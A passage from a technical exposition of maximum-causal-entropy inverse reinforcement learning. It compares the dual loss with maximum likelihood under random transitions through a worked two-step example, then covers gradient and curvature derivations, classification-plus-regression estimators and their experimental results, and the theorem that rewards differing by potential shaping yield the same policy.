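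In the two-step example, only action b has a random result. The residual is ½(V₂(y) − V₂(x)) for a run in which b leads to y, and the negative of that if b leads to x. At θ = (2, 4), these values are ±0.946. Suppose an agent with these weights takes b in 28 of 100 runs, reaching y 16 times and x 12 times. The average residual is then 4 × 0.946/100 ≈ 0.038. Its standard deviation is about 0.05 for 100 runs and falls in proportion to 1/√n. Sampling error in the estimated weights typically falls at the same rate, so the choice of loss can still affect accuracy in large samples.

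### When the losses agree on a finite sample

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call two minimisation problems equivalent if a one-to-one map pairs their candidates and a strictly increasing function converts one objective into the other. The map then also pairs their minimisers. They count all rewards with the same soft-optimal policy as one candidate. They prove that, for any class of bounded rewards, minimising the dual loss is equivalent in expectation to maximum likelihood over the soft-optimal policies of the class. If the starting state and the transitions are deterministic, every residual is zero and the equivalence also holds on any finite sample.

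In the deterministic case, the result also follows from the path probabilities, which are proportional to exp(total reward/β). Gleave and Toyer show that for β = 1 the normalising constant is exp(V₁(s₁)). The negative log-probability of a path is therefore V₁(s₁) minus its total reward, which is the dual loss.

If the transitions are deterministic but the starting state is random, only δ₀ remains. Adding its average to the dual loss replaces J\* with the mean of V₁ over the recorded starting states. The negative log-likelihood is then the dual loss for the sample's starting distribution, up to the factor β, so it is convex. Using that distribution in the dual loss gives the exact likelihood with no extra computation.

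Leaving it out can leave the dual loss with no minimum. Consider a one-step version of the example where the agent starts in x or y with probability 1/2 and makes only the choice that belonged to step 2. If 60 of 100 runs start in y and all 60 take a there, the second component of φ̂ is 0.6. No policy can raise that component above 0.5, because half of all runs start in x. The dual loss therefore falls without limit as θy grows, by about 0.1 per unit. If the loss uses the recorded starting states instead of the true distribution, V(y) gets weight 0.6 and the loss cannot go below zero.

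The same repair doesn't work for random transitions. The soft recursion doesn't use the starting distribution, so changing that distribution doesn't change the modelled policy, but the recursion uses the transition probabilities at every step. Replacing them with the sample frequencies would make the residuals average to zero, but the modelled agent would also plan with those frequencies. If b occurred once in the sample and led to y, the agent would plan as if b always led to y, and would be indifferent between a and b at step 1.

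### A run on which they disagree

To prove that the likelihood can lose convexity, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the two-step process with a single demonstration: the agent starts in x, takes b, happens to reach y, and takes a. With β = 1, its negative log-likelihood is

log(1 + exp(½(V₂(y) − V₂(x)))) + log(1 + exp(−θy)),

where V₂(x) = log(1 + exp θx) and V₂(y) = log(1 + exp θy). The first term comes from choosing b at step 1 and the second from choosing a in y. The dual loss is V₁(x) − θy. They evaluate the likelihood at two rewards and at the point halfway between them; the dual loss and the residual follow from the same formulas.

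| θ | Dual loss | Residual | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| (−1, 3), the midpoint | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| (−4, 2) | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

A convex function is never higher at a midpoint than the average of its endpoint values. The dual loss meets this condition, with a midpoint value of 0.275 and an endpoint average of 0.386. Quasiconvexity is a weaker condition, which requires only that the function is never higher at a midpoint than the larger of its endpoint values. The negative log-likelihood fails even this condition, because its midpoint value of 1.643 exceeds both endpoint values, 1.292 and 1.480, so no increasing rescaling can make it convex.

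The residual causes the failure. Each soft value is convex in the reward, but the residual subtracts one average of soft values from another, and the difference of two convex functions can be convex, concave or neither. Here the residual is ½V₂(y) − ½V₂(x), which is concave in θx. With deterministic transitions, the next step adds back the same value that was subtracted, so no concave part remains.

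A search can still succeed when the negative log-likelihood is nonconvex, but success is no longer guaranteed. In this example, the derivative of the negative log-likelihood with respect to θx is negative everywhere, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a false minimum. With more runs, the imbalance between lucky and unlucky transitions shrinks relative to n. Since the dual loss in this example curves upwards in every direction, the negative log-likelihood will eventually be convex too within any bounded region of θ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether maximising the likelihood is computationally tractable in general when transitions are random.

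For the single run, a descent step at θ = (2, 4) moves each weight in opposite directions under the two losses. The modelled agent's feature expectations are (0.123, 0.845), while the run collected (0, 1). The gradient of the dual loss is the first vector minus the second, (0.123, −0.155), so a descent step lowers θx and raises θy. The gradient of the negative log-likelihood is (−0.317, 0.336), so a descent step raises θx and lowers θy.

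The reason is that b happened to lead to y. The agent could have got y for certain by taking a. Taking b instead halved the chance of y in return for a chance of x, which suggests that x is worth more, relative to y, than the weights (2, 4) imply. The likelihood conditions on the states the agent visited, so it doesn't treat the result of the coin toss as evidence about the reward. The dual loss uses only feature totals, and the total for this run contains y and no x, just as it would if the agent had taken a.

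We can check this by letting the coin fall the other way, so that b leads to x and the agent takes a there.

| State reached after b | Gradient of the dual loss | Gradient of the negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| y | (0.123, −0.155) | (−0.317, 0.336) |
| x | (−0.877, 0.845) | (−0.436, 0.354) |
| Average of the two | (−0.377, 0.345) | (−0.377, 0.345) |

The gradients of the dual loss and the likelihood agree when averaged over the coin, as the identity implies. The gradient of the dual loss changes sign depending on how the coin lands, while the gradient of the likelihood changes only a little.

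On the single run y, neither loss has a minimum at finite weights, and the fitted policies diverge as minimisation continues. The dual loss approaches zero as θy grows with θx held fixed. In that limit the modelled agent always takes a at step 1, although the demonstrator took b, so the likelihood of the run falls to zero. The negative log-likelihood approaches zero if θy grows and θx grows faster, and in that limit the agent always takes b. The same effect occurs in larger samples, in proportion to their imbalance.

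### What the original papers assume

In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues called the difference between demonstrated and modelled features the gradient of the log-likelihood, and wrote that, because the problem is convex, standard gradient methods converge to the maximum likelihood estimate of the weights. Both statements are wrong in general when transitions are random and features are averaged directly over a finite sample. On the run above, the feature difference has the opposite sign to the likelihood gradient for both weights.

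A version of the claim holds under a condition that Ziebart and colleagues mention elsewhere in the same paper. They observe that some policy is sure to achieve the prescribed features if the empirical expectations are computed with the given transition probabilities, as the model's are. An analyst could do this by estimating how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, then computing the features that a policy with those frequencies would collect under P. The residuals then vanish because the calculation averages over every possible next state. The resulting loss is β times a log loss that weights each state by how often the estimated policy would reach it under P, regardless of how often it appears in the sample.

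That calculation needs an estimate for every state the policy might reach, which a small sample may not provide. The single run above contains no choice in x at step 2, although b leads there half the time. The gradient theorem in the 2010 paper is therefore stated in terms of the empirical features given the complete policy. The paper suggests a penalty on the weights for small samples, which limits how much a lucky transition can change them but does not turn the dual loss into the likelihood.

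Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), justifies the principle by the worst-case log loss. That argument doesn't depend on the dual loss being the likelihood of a particular sample.

Gleave and Toyer warn that the values would not cancel if the demonstrator's distribution were a finite set of samples, but they call the assumption a reasonable approximation for large data sets. Their algorithm nevertheless computes the demonstrator's features directly from the recorded trajectories. When transitions are random, a program that follows it therefore minimises the dual loss, even if its documentation calls the objective something else.

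Gleave and Toyer also assume that the demonstrator acts in the same decision process as the model. If the transition model is wrong, the losses can differ even with unlimited data. Suppose b really leads to y with probability 0.8, but both the analyst and the demonstrator believe the coin is fair. At θ = (2, 4), the average residual then tends to 0.280 × 0.3 × 1.891 ≈ 0.159 instead of zero. The likelihood still identifies the weights, because it evaluates each choice under the demonstrator's beliefs. The dual loss gives the wrong weights, because the demonstrated features reflect the real coin and the modelled features reflect a fair one. If the demonstrator knew the real odds and only the analyst had them wrong, there would be no reason to trust the weights from either loss.

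### Rewards that are logarithms of a policy

There is one class of rewards for which the losses coincide on every sample, however random the transitions are. Take any policy p whose log-probabilities are bounded, and define the reward as

rₜ(s, a) = β log pₜ(a | s).

At the last step, Q equals this reward, so V = β log Σₐ p(a | s) = β log 1 = 0. At the step before, the future value is therefore zero, and the same calculation gives V = 0 again. By backward induction, V is zero at every state and step, and the soft-optimal policy is p. Every residual is a difference between these values, so it is also zero. The dual loss of a run is then −β Σ log pₜ(aₜ | sₜ).

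Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call these rewards myopic, because the agent can choose well by looking only at the immediate reward. They conclude that maximum likelihood over a class of policies is equivalent to minimising the dual loss over the corresponding myopic rewards, both in expectation and on any finite sample. Behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to demonstrated actions by supervised learning, is therefore a special case of minimising the dual loss, with a reward class that has no structure beyond that of the policies.

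The myopic reward contains no information beyond the policy. Every soft-optimal policy has one, and it differs from the reward that produced the policy by a potential shaping term, Vₜ(s) minus the expected Vₜ₊₁ of the next state. At θ = (2, 4), for example, the myopic reward is −0.328 for a and −1.274 for b at step 1, and then −0.018 for a in y. Both rewards give the same policy and therefore the same likelihood, but on the run that takes b, reaches y and takes a, the dual loss is 1.292 for the myopic reward and 0.346 for the original.

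On a finite sample, the dual loss can be lower for one of two rewards that behaviour in this environment cannot distinguish. The estimate can then drift along shaping directions if the reward class contains them. The dual loss can be convex in the reward while the likelihood is nonconvex in θ, because evaluating the likelihood at θ amounts to evaluating the dual loss at the myopic reward β log π_θ, which is a nonlinear function of θ.

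### Discounted rewards

Many applications discount later rewards, so that the reward at step t counts γᵗ⁻¹ times as much as one at step 1, with γ between 0 and 1. The soft recursion becomes Qₜ = rₜ + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′), and each action's log loss is

−β log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) = Vₜ(sₜ) − rₜ(sₜ, aₜ) − γ Σ P(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) Vₜ₊₁(s′).

The values no longer cancel in a plain sum, because each one enters with weight 1 and leaves with weight γ. Multiplying the equation for step t by γᵗ⁻¹ restores the cancellation:

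β Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ (−log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ)) = J\* − Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ rₜ(sₜ, aₜ) + (δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …),

where J\* is now the best discounted sum of reward and entropy. In expectation, then, the discounted dual loss equals β times the log loss with later steps down-weighted, which corresponds to what Gleave and Toyer call the discounted likelihood. For the run that takes b, reaches y and takes a, at θ = (2, 4) and γ = 0.9, the dual loss is 0.372 and the weighted residual 0.851. Their sum, 1.223, equals the log loss of the first action, 1.207, plus 0.9 times that of the second, 0.018.

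The weights reduce the influence of later choices in long runs. With γ = 0.9, a choice at step 50 counts less than one per cent as much as a choice at step 1. If the problem is well-specified, the true reward still minimises the expected loss, because its policy best predicts the action at every step and the weights only change how much each step counts. If the problem is misspecified, the fitted policy follows the demonstrator's early choices more closely than the later ones.

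An analyst can also keep the discounting agent but give every recorded action full weight, which is ordinary maximum likelihood. With deterministic transitions, β times the negative log-likelihood of a run is then

V₁(s₁) + (1 − γ)(V₂(s₂) + … + V_T(s_T)) − Σₜ rₜ(sₜ, aₜ).

This is convex in the reward because every soft value has a non-negative weight. It differs from the discounted dual loss even though the environment has no randomness.

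## Gradients, curvature and ways of computing the estimate

The dual loss and the log loss both depend on θ through the soft values, so differentiating the soft recursion once gives both gradients. Differentiating it again gives the curvature, which determines how quickly a search converges. A computer can do these calculations exactly when the problem is small and the transitions are known. Larger problems require approximations to the planning, the transitions or the reward, and each approximation weakens the guarantees differently.

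### Both gradients from one recursion

Let Fₜ(s, a) be the expected sum of features from step t onwards if the agent takes a in s and then follows π_θ. Let Gₜ(s) be the average of Fₜ(s, a) over the actions that π_θ would choose in s. In the soft recursion, the derivative of Vₜ(s) is the average of the derivatives of Qₜ(s, a), weighted by the policy. The derivative of Qₜ(s, a) is φ(s, a) plus the expected derivative of the next state's value. F and G satisfy these same two equations, so

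∇Qₜ(s, a) = Fₜ(s, a) and ∇Vₜ(s) = Gₜ(s).

Averaging G₁ over starting states gives φ(π_θ), so the gradient of the dual loss is again φ(π_θ) − φ̂. For the likelihood, log πₜ(a | s) = (Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s))/β, and therefore

∇ log πₜ(a | s) = Aₜ(s, a)/β, where Aₜ(s, a) = Fₜ(s, a) − Gₜ(s).

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call A the feature advantage. It measures how much more of each feature the agent can expect after taking a than after drawing an action from its policy in that state. The gradient of the log-likelihood is 1/β times the sum of the feature advantages of the demonstrated actions.

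In the two-step example at θ = (2, 4) and β = 1, the values are:

| Step and state | Action | Expected features F | Feature advantage A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, x | a | (0, 0.982) | (−0.123, 0.137) |
| 1, x | b | (0.440, 0.491) | (0.317, −0.354) |
| 2, x | a | (1, 0) | (0.119, 0) |
| 2, x | b | (0, 0) | (−0.881, 0) |
| 2, y | a | (0, 1) | (0, 0.018) |
| 2, y | b | (0, 0) | (0, −0.982) |

The policy-weighted average of A is zero in every state, so the advantages are largest for actions to which the model assigns low probability. Demonstrating b in y changes the gradient a great deal, while demonstrating a there barely changes it.

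In the first section, one demonstration takes a, reaches y and takes a, and the other takes b, stays in x and takes a. Their summed advantages are (−0.123, 0.155) and (0.436, −0.354). The gradient of the log loss is minus their average, (−0.157, 0.099). The gradient of the dual loss is (0.123, 0.845) − (0.5, 0.5) = (−0.377, 0.345). Descent on either loss raises θx and lowers θy, but the step is two to four times as large for the dual loss because the transition after b is evidence only under that loss.

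### The curvature of the dual loss

The second derivative of the dual loss is the rate at which φ(π_θ) changes with θ. Let Z be the sum of the feature advantages along a run drawn from π_θ. Since the transition probabilities don't depend on θ, the gradient of the run's log-probability is Z/β. Differentiating the expectation of the feature total φ(τ) therefore gives

∇φ(π_θ) = (1/β) E[φ(τ) Zᵀ].

The feature total splits in the same way as the total reward did in the residual identity:

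φ(τ) = φ(π_θ) + Z + M,

where M adds up the differences between G in the state reached and its expected value before the transition. Each feature advantage has mean zero given the state, and each term of M has mean zero given the state and action before it. Products of a term in Z and a term in M therefore average to zero, as do products of advantages from different steps. What remains is

∇²D(θ) = (1/β) E[ZZᵀ] = (1/β) Σₜ E[Aₜ Aₜᵀ].

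The Hessian ∇²D(θ) is E[ZZᵀ]/β, where E[ZZᵀ] is the covariance of the summed feature advantages Z. The Fisher information I(θ), which measures how much information a run gives about θ, is the covariance of the log-likelihood gradient Z/β. It equals E[ZZᵀ]/β², so ∇²D(θ) = β I(θ).

The demonstrations don't appear in this formula, because φ̂ enters the dual loss only through a linear term. An analyst can therefore compute the curvature at any θ before collecting data. Since the expected log loss is D/β, its second derivative equals I(θ), even for a demonstrator who isn't soft-optimal. In most statistical models, this equality is guaranteed only when the model is correct and evaluated at its true parameters.

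At θ = (2, 4), the Hessian of the example has diagonal entries 0.054 and 0.064 and off-diagonal entry −0.044. The curvature is about 0.103 in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other, but only 0.015 in the direction that raises both. The second value is small because raising both weights has little effect on the choice at step 1, and the agent already takes action a nearly every time at step 2. If the curvature in some direction were zero, moving θ in that direction would not change behaviour.

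When transitions are random, the covariance of the feature totals approximates this Hessian poorly. In the example, the covariance entries are 0.108, 0.131 and −0.104, about twice as large as the Hessian's, because they include the randomness of the coin toss after b. When transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, M is zero and the two matrices agree up to the factor 1/β.

The curvature also changes with θ. At (0, 0) it lies between 0.076 and 0.205, depending on the direction. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound how fast it can change by computing the third derivative, which is 1/β² times the expected product of three components of Z. If Z is never longer than B, the curvature in any direction changes by at most a factor of e when θ moves a distance β/B. This distance is short at low temperatures, so a quadratic approximation to the loss may hold only near the point around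 which it is expanded.

### The algorithm for small problems

When the states fit in a table and the transition probabilities are known, each iteration has three steps:

1. Work backwards from step T to step 1, computing Q, V and the policy from the current θ.
2. Work forwards from the starting distribution, moving probability through the policy and the transitions to obtain the occupancy measure. Sum the features against it to get φ(π_θ).
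3. Replace θ with θ − η(φ(π_θ) − φ̂), where η is the step size.

The search stops when the mismatch in features is small enough. This scheme, which Gleave and Toyer call dual ascent, solves for the policy exactly and then takes a single gradient step on the reward weights.

Each pass visits every combination of time, state, action and possible next state once. With T time steps, S states, A actions and at most k possible next states, this takes about T·S·A·k multiplications, plus T·S·A·d for d features. For ships on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, with four headings to choose from, three possible outcomes per move and 100 steps, a pass takes about 12 million multiplications. A program that stored the transitions as a full matrix and multiplied by its zeros too would need 40 billion.

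The gradient of the log loss uses the same backward pass but a different forward pass. The program adds a unit of probability at each state the demonstrator visited, spreads it over actions according to the policy, subtracts a unit from the action the demonstrator took, and carries the remainder forward through the transitions. Summing the features against these signed amounts and dividing by n gives β times the gradient of the log loss. This takes about the same amount of computation as for the dual loss, so with known transitions an analyst has no computational reason to prefer one gradient to the other.

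Because the dual loss is convex, gradient descent on it has an explicit convergence guarantee. If the feature total of every run has norm at most b, the curvature is at most b²/β, and the step size η = β/b² is safe. Starting from zero, the loss after K iterations exceeds its minimum by at most b²|θ\*|²/(2βK), where θ\* is a minimiser, by the standard bound for smooth convex functions. With the true weights (2, 4) and exact demonstrated features, the bound is 10/K, so 1,000 iterations guarantee a loss within 0.01 of the minimum. Close to the minimum, each step removes only 1.5 per cent of the error in the direction that raises both weights, so halving that error takes about 46 steps.

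Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian to correct for such differences in curvature. From (0, 0), one gradient step with η = 1 reaches (−0.002, 0.470), while one Newton step reaches (0.446, 2.346), much closer to (2, 4). But each Newton iteration has to compute F for every feature and solve a system of d equations, which takes a lot of computation when there are many features.

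With discounting and no final step, the backward pass has no starting point, so the program repeats the soft recursion until the values converge. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that each repetition multiplies the largest error in Q by at most the discount factor γ. Reducing the error a hundredfold takes 44 repetitions at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99, and the program has to do this for every θ it tries. Kang also proves that the model is the same as the dynamic discrete choice model in economics, where each action carries a random bonus that the analyst can't see and the agent always picks the best action, bonus included. If the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution of unit scale and mean zero, the choice probabilities are those of the soft-optimal policy at β = 1. John Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm of 1987 solved this problem with a similar pair of loops,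 one for the values and one for the parameters.

### When the planner is only approximate

In a large problem, the analyst usually trains a policy by reinforcement learning and stops before it is exactly soft-optimal. Suppose the policy π falls short of the best entropy-regularised value under θ by ε. By the argument that gave the gradient of the dual loss, every other θ′ satisfies

D(θ′) ≥ D(θ) − ε + (θ′ − θ)·(φ(π) − φ̂).

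The feature mismatch of an approximate policy therefore still gives a lower bound on the loss everywhere, although this bound is too low by ε at θ. Small planning errors make the search less precise but don't invalidate it.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour reduce the minimisation of the dual loss to no-regret learning, which avoids solving the planning problem at every iteration. One learner chooses reward weights θ₁, …, θ_K to make Λ small, and the other chooses policies π₁, …, π_K to make it large, where Λ(π, θ) is the Lagrangian from the proof of duality. A learner's regret is how much worse it does in total than the best single choice in hindsight. Write R_θ and R_π for the two regrets, and θ̄ for the average of the weights. The standard argument for such games takes three steps:

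- Λ is affine in θ, so D(θ̄) is the largest average of Λ(π, θₖ) that any single policy could achieve. This is at most the average of Λ(πₖ, θₖ) plus R_π/K.
- The average of Λ(πₖ, θₖ) is at most the smallest average of Λ(πₖ, θ) for any single θ, plus R_θ/K.
- Λ(πₖ, θ) never exceeds D(θ), so that smallest average is at most the minimum of D.

Together these give

D(θ̄) − min D ≤ (R_θ + R_π)/K.

If the weights have length at most B and the feature mismatch has length at most g, gradient steps with a suitable step size keep R_θ below Bg√K. The reward learner's contribution to the error then falls like 1/√K. This is slower than the 1/K rate for exact planning, but each iteration can take much less computation. The guarantee applies to the average of the weights over all iterations, and it requires a policy learner whose regret also grows more slowly than K. Such a learner is easier to obtain in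 the tabular case than with neural networks. The argument also requires Λ to be affine in the reward parameters, so it doesn't apply to the likelihood with random transitions.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, maximise the likelihood in a single loop, following each policy-improvement step with one stochastic gradient step on the reward. They prove that this converges to a stationary point, which is a weaker guarantee than reaching the minimum of a convex loss, because the gradient can also be zero at a poor reward.

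If the program can't compute the occupancy measure, it can run the policy m times in a simulator and average the features, but this sampling adds noise to all of these methods. In the example at (2, 4), 100 runs give a standard error of 0.036 for the second feature expectation. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 1,300 runs. Extra runs take more computing time but don't require more demonstrations, so the analyst can make this error much smaller than the sampling error in φ̂.

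### Neural-network rewards

A neural network replaces θ·φ(s, a) with a function r_w(s, a) of many parameters w. The backward and forward passes don't change. By the chain rule, the gradient of the dual loss is

Σ (μₜ(s, a) − μ̂ₜ(s, a)) ∇r_w(s, a),

summed over steps, states and actions, where μ̂ₜ(s, a) is the fraction of demonstrations that are in s and take a at step t. The program lowers the reward where the modelled agent goes too often and raises it where the demonstrator goes more often.

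The second derivative now has two terms. The first is the covariance of advantages, computed with ∇r_w in place of the features, and is never negative. The second, Σ (μₜ − μ̂ₜ) ∇²r_w, can have either sign. This second term is zero when the two occupancy measures agree, so a network that reproduces the demonstrations exactly is at a minimum. Elsewhere, the loss may be nonconvex.

A single choice is enough to show the problem. Let a have reward w₁w₂ and b have reward zero, which is a two-layer network reduced to one number per layer. If the demonstrator takes a 90 per cent of the time, the dual loss at β = 1 is

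log(1 + exp(w₁w₂)) − 0.9 w₁w₂.

At w₁ = w₂ = 0 the gradient is zero, although the modelled agent takes action a only half the time. The loss there is 0.693, compared with 0.325 at the minimum, where w₁w₂ = log 9. A search that starts exactly at zero stays there, and one that starts nearby moves away slowly.

Gleave and Toyer nevertheless count scaling as one of the framework's main successes. *Maximum Entropy Deep IRL* learned rewards for grid worlds from pixels, and guided cost learning and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning later handled simulated robots with continuous movements. Gleave and Toyer contrast these results with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a distribution over rewards but had only worked in fairly simple environments, such as small, discrete ones. The successes show that gradient methods can find useful rewards in practice, but not that a particular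 run has found the best one.

### Learning from recorded transitions alone

Often the analyst has neither the transition probabilities nor a simulator, only a log of states, actions and next states. The analyst can estimate the transitions first and then run the tabular algorithm, but when states consist of many continuous variables, the transitions may be harder to estimate than the reward.

Kang explains why the estimate can't be avoided by fitting Q directly and penalising violations of the soft recursion in the log. For each recorded transition, the penalty is the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the reward plus the discounted soft value of the state reached. A single next state gives an unbiased estimate of the expected value, but after squaring, the penalty also includes the variance of the next state's value.

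In the two-step example, the soft value after b is always 0.946 above or below its average. The squared difference for b is therefore 0.894 even at the true weights, where the recursion holds exactly. The program can reduce this penalty by bringing the values of x and y closer together, which distorts the reward. With deterministic transitions the variance is zero, so the problem disappears. Kang's lecture note describes a 2025 estimator by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues that corrects the bias with a min-max objective, alternating gradient steps between the minimization and the maximization.

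### One classification and a few regressions

van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, avoid solving a soft planning problem altogether. Their method starts from the myopic reward log π(a | s), which fits any behaviour perfectly at β = 1. Estimating it is an ordinary classification problem: predict the action from the state. Other rewards that fit equally well differ from it by potential shaping, so the analyst must choose a normalisation, such as a reward of zero for one reference action in every state. Given that choice, the missing potential solves a linear equation.

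In general, the normalisation specifies a reference policy ν and requires the average reward under ν in state s to be g(s). For a reference action with zero reward, ν always takes that action and g is zero. Let u(s, a) be the estimated log-probability of a in s. The method then finds the function q that satisfies

q(s, a) = u(s, a) − g(s) + γ E[average of q(s′, a′) over a′ from ν],

where the expectation is over the next state s′. This is the ordinary value of following ν when the reward is u − g, with no maximum and no log-sum-exp. The recovered reward is q(s, a), minus the average of q in s under ν, plus g(s).

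The program solves for q by repeated regression. It starts with q = 0, computes the right-hand side for each recorded transition using the next state in the log, and fits a new q to these targets. The variance of the next state adds noise to the targets, but because they stay fixed during each regression, distorting q cannot reduce that noise, whereas it can under the squared penalty above. The error from stopping early shrinks by a factor of γ each round, so the number of rounds only needs to grow like log n. The program can use any classifier and any regression method, including neural networks and boosted trees.

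The finite-horizon version, solved backwards without discounting, recovers the rewards in the two-step example exactly. Action b has reward zero everywhere, so it can serve as the reference action. At step 2, the soft value of a state is minus the log-probability of b, which is −log 0.119 ≈ 2.127 in x and −log 0.018 ≈ 4.018 in y. Adding log π(a) to these values gives rewards of 2 and 4 for action a. At step 1, the soft value is the sum of −log 0.280 and the average of the two later values, which is 4.346. The recovered reward of a is then log 0.720 + 4.346 − 4.018 = 0, its true value.

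This calculation relies on the probabilities of rare actions. Suppose the log contains 100 visits to y. The estimated reward of a is log 99 ≈ 4.60 if the agent took b once, 3.48 if it took b three times, and infinite if it never took b. Classifiers that pool information across states reduce this problem, and van der Laan and colleagues also suggest keeping the estimated probabilities away from zero.

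Their error bound reflects this weakness. For typical classes of functions, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the root-mean-square error of the reward is at most of order

(C/(1 − γ)) · (approximation error + √(d₁/n) + √(d₂/(pn))),

where d₁ and d₂ measure the complexity of the regression and classification models, n is the number of recorded transitions and p is the smallest action probability. The factor C is large if the log rarely contains the states and actions that the reference policy would produce. If the demonstrator almost never takes the reference action, C is large and p is small, and the bound says little. The analyst can choose a reference policy close to the demonstrator's to reduce C, but doing so doesn't change p.

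The revised version of the paper calls the method GenPQR and tests it in a simulated environment with continuous five-dimensional states, five actions and γ = 0.9. A soft-optimal planner generates the behaviour in runs of ten steps, and one action always has reward zero, so both the choice model and the normalisation are correct. Transitions are deterministic, except that a run restarts at random when it leaves the permitted region. Each result is an average over 100 repetitions.

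Van der Laan and colleagues mainly compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, a 2020 method by Geng and colleagues that first estimates values for the reference action, using only the transitions where the agent took it. With 200 runs and a rare reference action, DeepPQR could use 311 transitions. The mean squared error of the reward was 2.60 for DeepPQR and 0.91 for GenPQR, with both methods using the same policy estimate. With 2,500 runs and a more common reference action, the errors were closer, at 0.70 for DeepPQR and 0.60 for GenPQR. When the number of actions increased from 5 to 40, the number of transitions DeepPQR could use fell from about 6,400 to 800. Its error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

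A second experiment, with 1,000 runs, compared more methods. The log loss in the table is for actions in held-out runs.

| Method | Mean squared error of reward | Correlation with true reward | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenPQR, direct classifier, neural regression | 0.37 | 0.81 | 1.546 |
| GenPQR, adversarial policy estimate, neural regression | 0.63 | 0.72 | 1.608 |
| GenPQR, direct classifier, boosted trees | 1.07 | 0.49 | 1.546 |
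| DeepPQR | 0.79 | 0.69 | 1.608 |
| Maximum entropy baseline | 1.17 | 0.35 | 1.624 |

Regression with boosted trees had nearly three times the error of neural regression, although both started from equally accurate classifiers. Predicting actions well therefore doesn't guarantee a good reward estimate, even in a simulation that satisfies the method's assumptions.

The low score of the maximum entropy baseline is weak evidence against maximum likelihood. The baseline fitted a neural network for Q with 150 gradient steps and then reported Q as the reward. Q includes future rewards, so it would differ from the reward even if the fit were perfect. The fit also seems to have been poor. If the log loss is an average per action, guessing uniformly among five actions would give a loss of log 5 ≈ 1.609, slightly better than the baseline's. The comparison doesn't include a tabular or fully converged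 maximum likelihood estimate.

In the last experiment there were 20 actions, and the analyst also had a separate sample of states and noisy rewards, without the actions. The analyst can use that sample to estimate the average reward in each state, though not the reward of any single action, and the average can serve as the normalisation. With 100 extra runs, this normalisation gave an error of 0.452, no better than the 0.443 from assuming a zero-reward action. With 5,000 runs, the error fell to 0.210. Supplying the true policy and the true state averages lowered it to 0.097, so more than half of the remaining error came from estimating those two inputs.

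## Proofs about which rewards produce the same behaviour

The regression method of van der Laan and colleagues needed a normalisation because many rewards explain the same choices equally well. Any of these rewards is enough for imitating the demonstrator in the same environment, since they all lead to the same policy there. The choice between them matters for predicting what the demonstrator would do if the environment changed. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, relate this to Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of economic forecasting. People change their decision rules when their circumstances change, so a forecaster needs to know the rewards they face as well as their past behaviour.

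For known transition probabilities and a fixed temperature, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping.

### The shaping theorem

Let r and r′ be two bounded rewards in the same environment, with the same β. Their soft-optimal policies agree in every state and at every step if and only if some function ψₜ(s), equal to zero after step T, satisfies

r′ₜ(s, a) = rₜ(s, a) + ψₜ(s) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) ψₜ₊₁(s′).

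Suppose first that r′ has this form. We show by working backwards that V′ = V + ψ, where V′ and Q′ are the soft values under r′. After step T all three terms are zero. If the claim holds at step t + 1, then

Q′ₜ(s, a) = r′ₜ(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) (Vₜ₊₁(s′) + ψₜ₊₁(s′)) = Qₜ(s, a) + ψₜ(s),

because the two terms in ψₜ₊₁ cancel. Adding the same number to every Q in a state adds that number to their log-sum-exp, so V′ₜ = Vₜ + ψₜ. The policy depends only on Q − V, where ψ cancels.

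Now suppose that the two policies agree. The log of their ratio is zero, so Q′ₜ(s, a) − V′ₜ(s) = Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s) for every action. Define ψ as V′ − V, which is zero after step T. Replacing each Q by its reward plus the expected next value gives

r′ₜ(s, a) − rₜ(s, a) = ψₜ(s) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) ψₜ₊₁(s′),

which completes the proof.

If rewards are discounted and there is no final step, the next-state term carries a factor γ and the induction has no base case. Kang instead checks that Q + ψ solves the soft recursion for the shaped reward. Each repetition of the recursion shrinks errors by the factor γ, so it has only one bounded solution, and Q + ψ must be the Q-function for the shaped reward.

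Cao and colleagues state the theorem for any policy that gives every action positive probability and any function v of the state. Exactly one reward has that policy as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value function, so the policy alone does not determine the value function. With n states and k actions, there are nk reward values to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to one. The n missing numbers are the values of v.

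Adding a constant c to the reward at every step is a special case of shaping, with ψₜ = (T − t + 1)c. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that shaping terms are exactly the rewards that would leave an agent with no entropy bonus indifferent between all actions in every state, whatever policy it followed afterwards.

The proof above also works for the older models that draw noisy choices from hard-maximum values, behaviour that Skalse and Abate (2024) call Boltzmann rationality in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Adding ψ to every Q-value in a state raises their maximum by ψ, just as it raises their log-sum-exp by ψ. The entropy bonus is therefore not the source of the ambiguity.

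### Two explanations of the same agent

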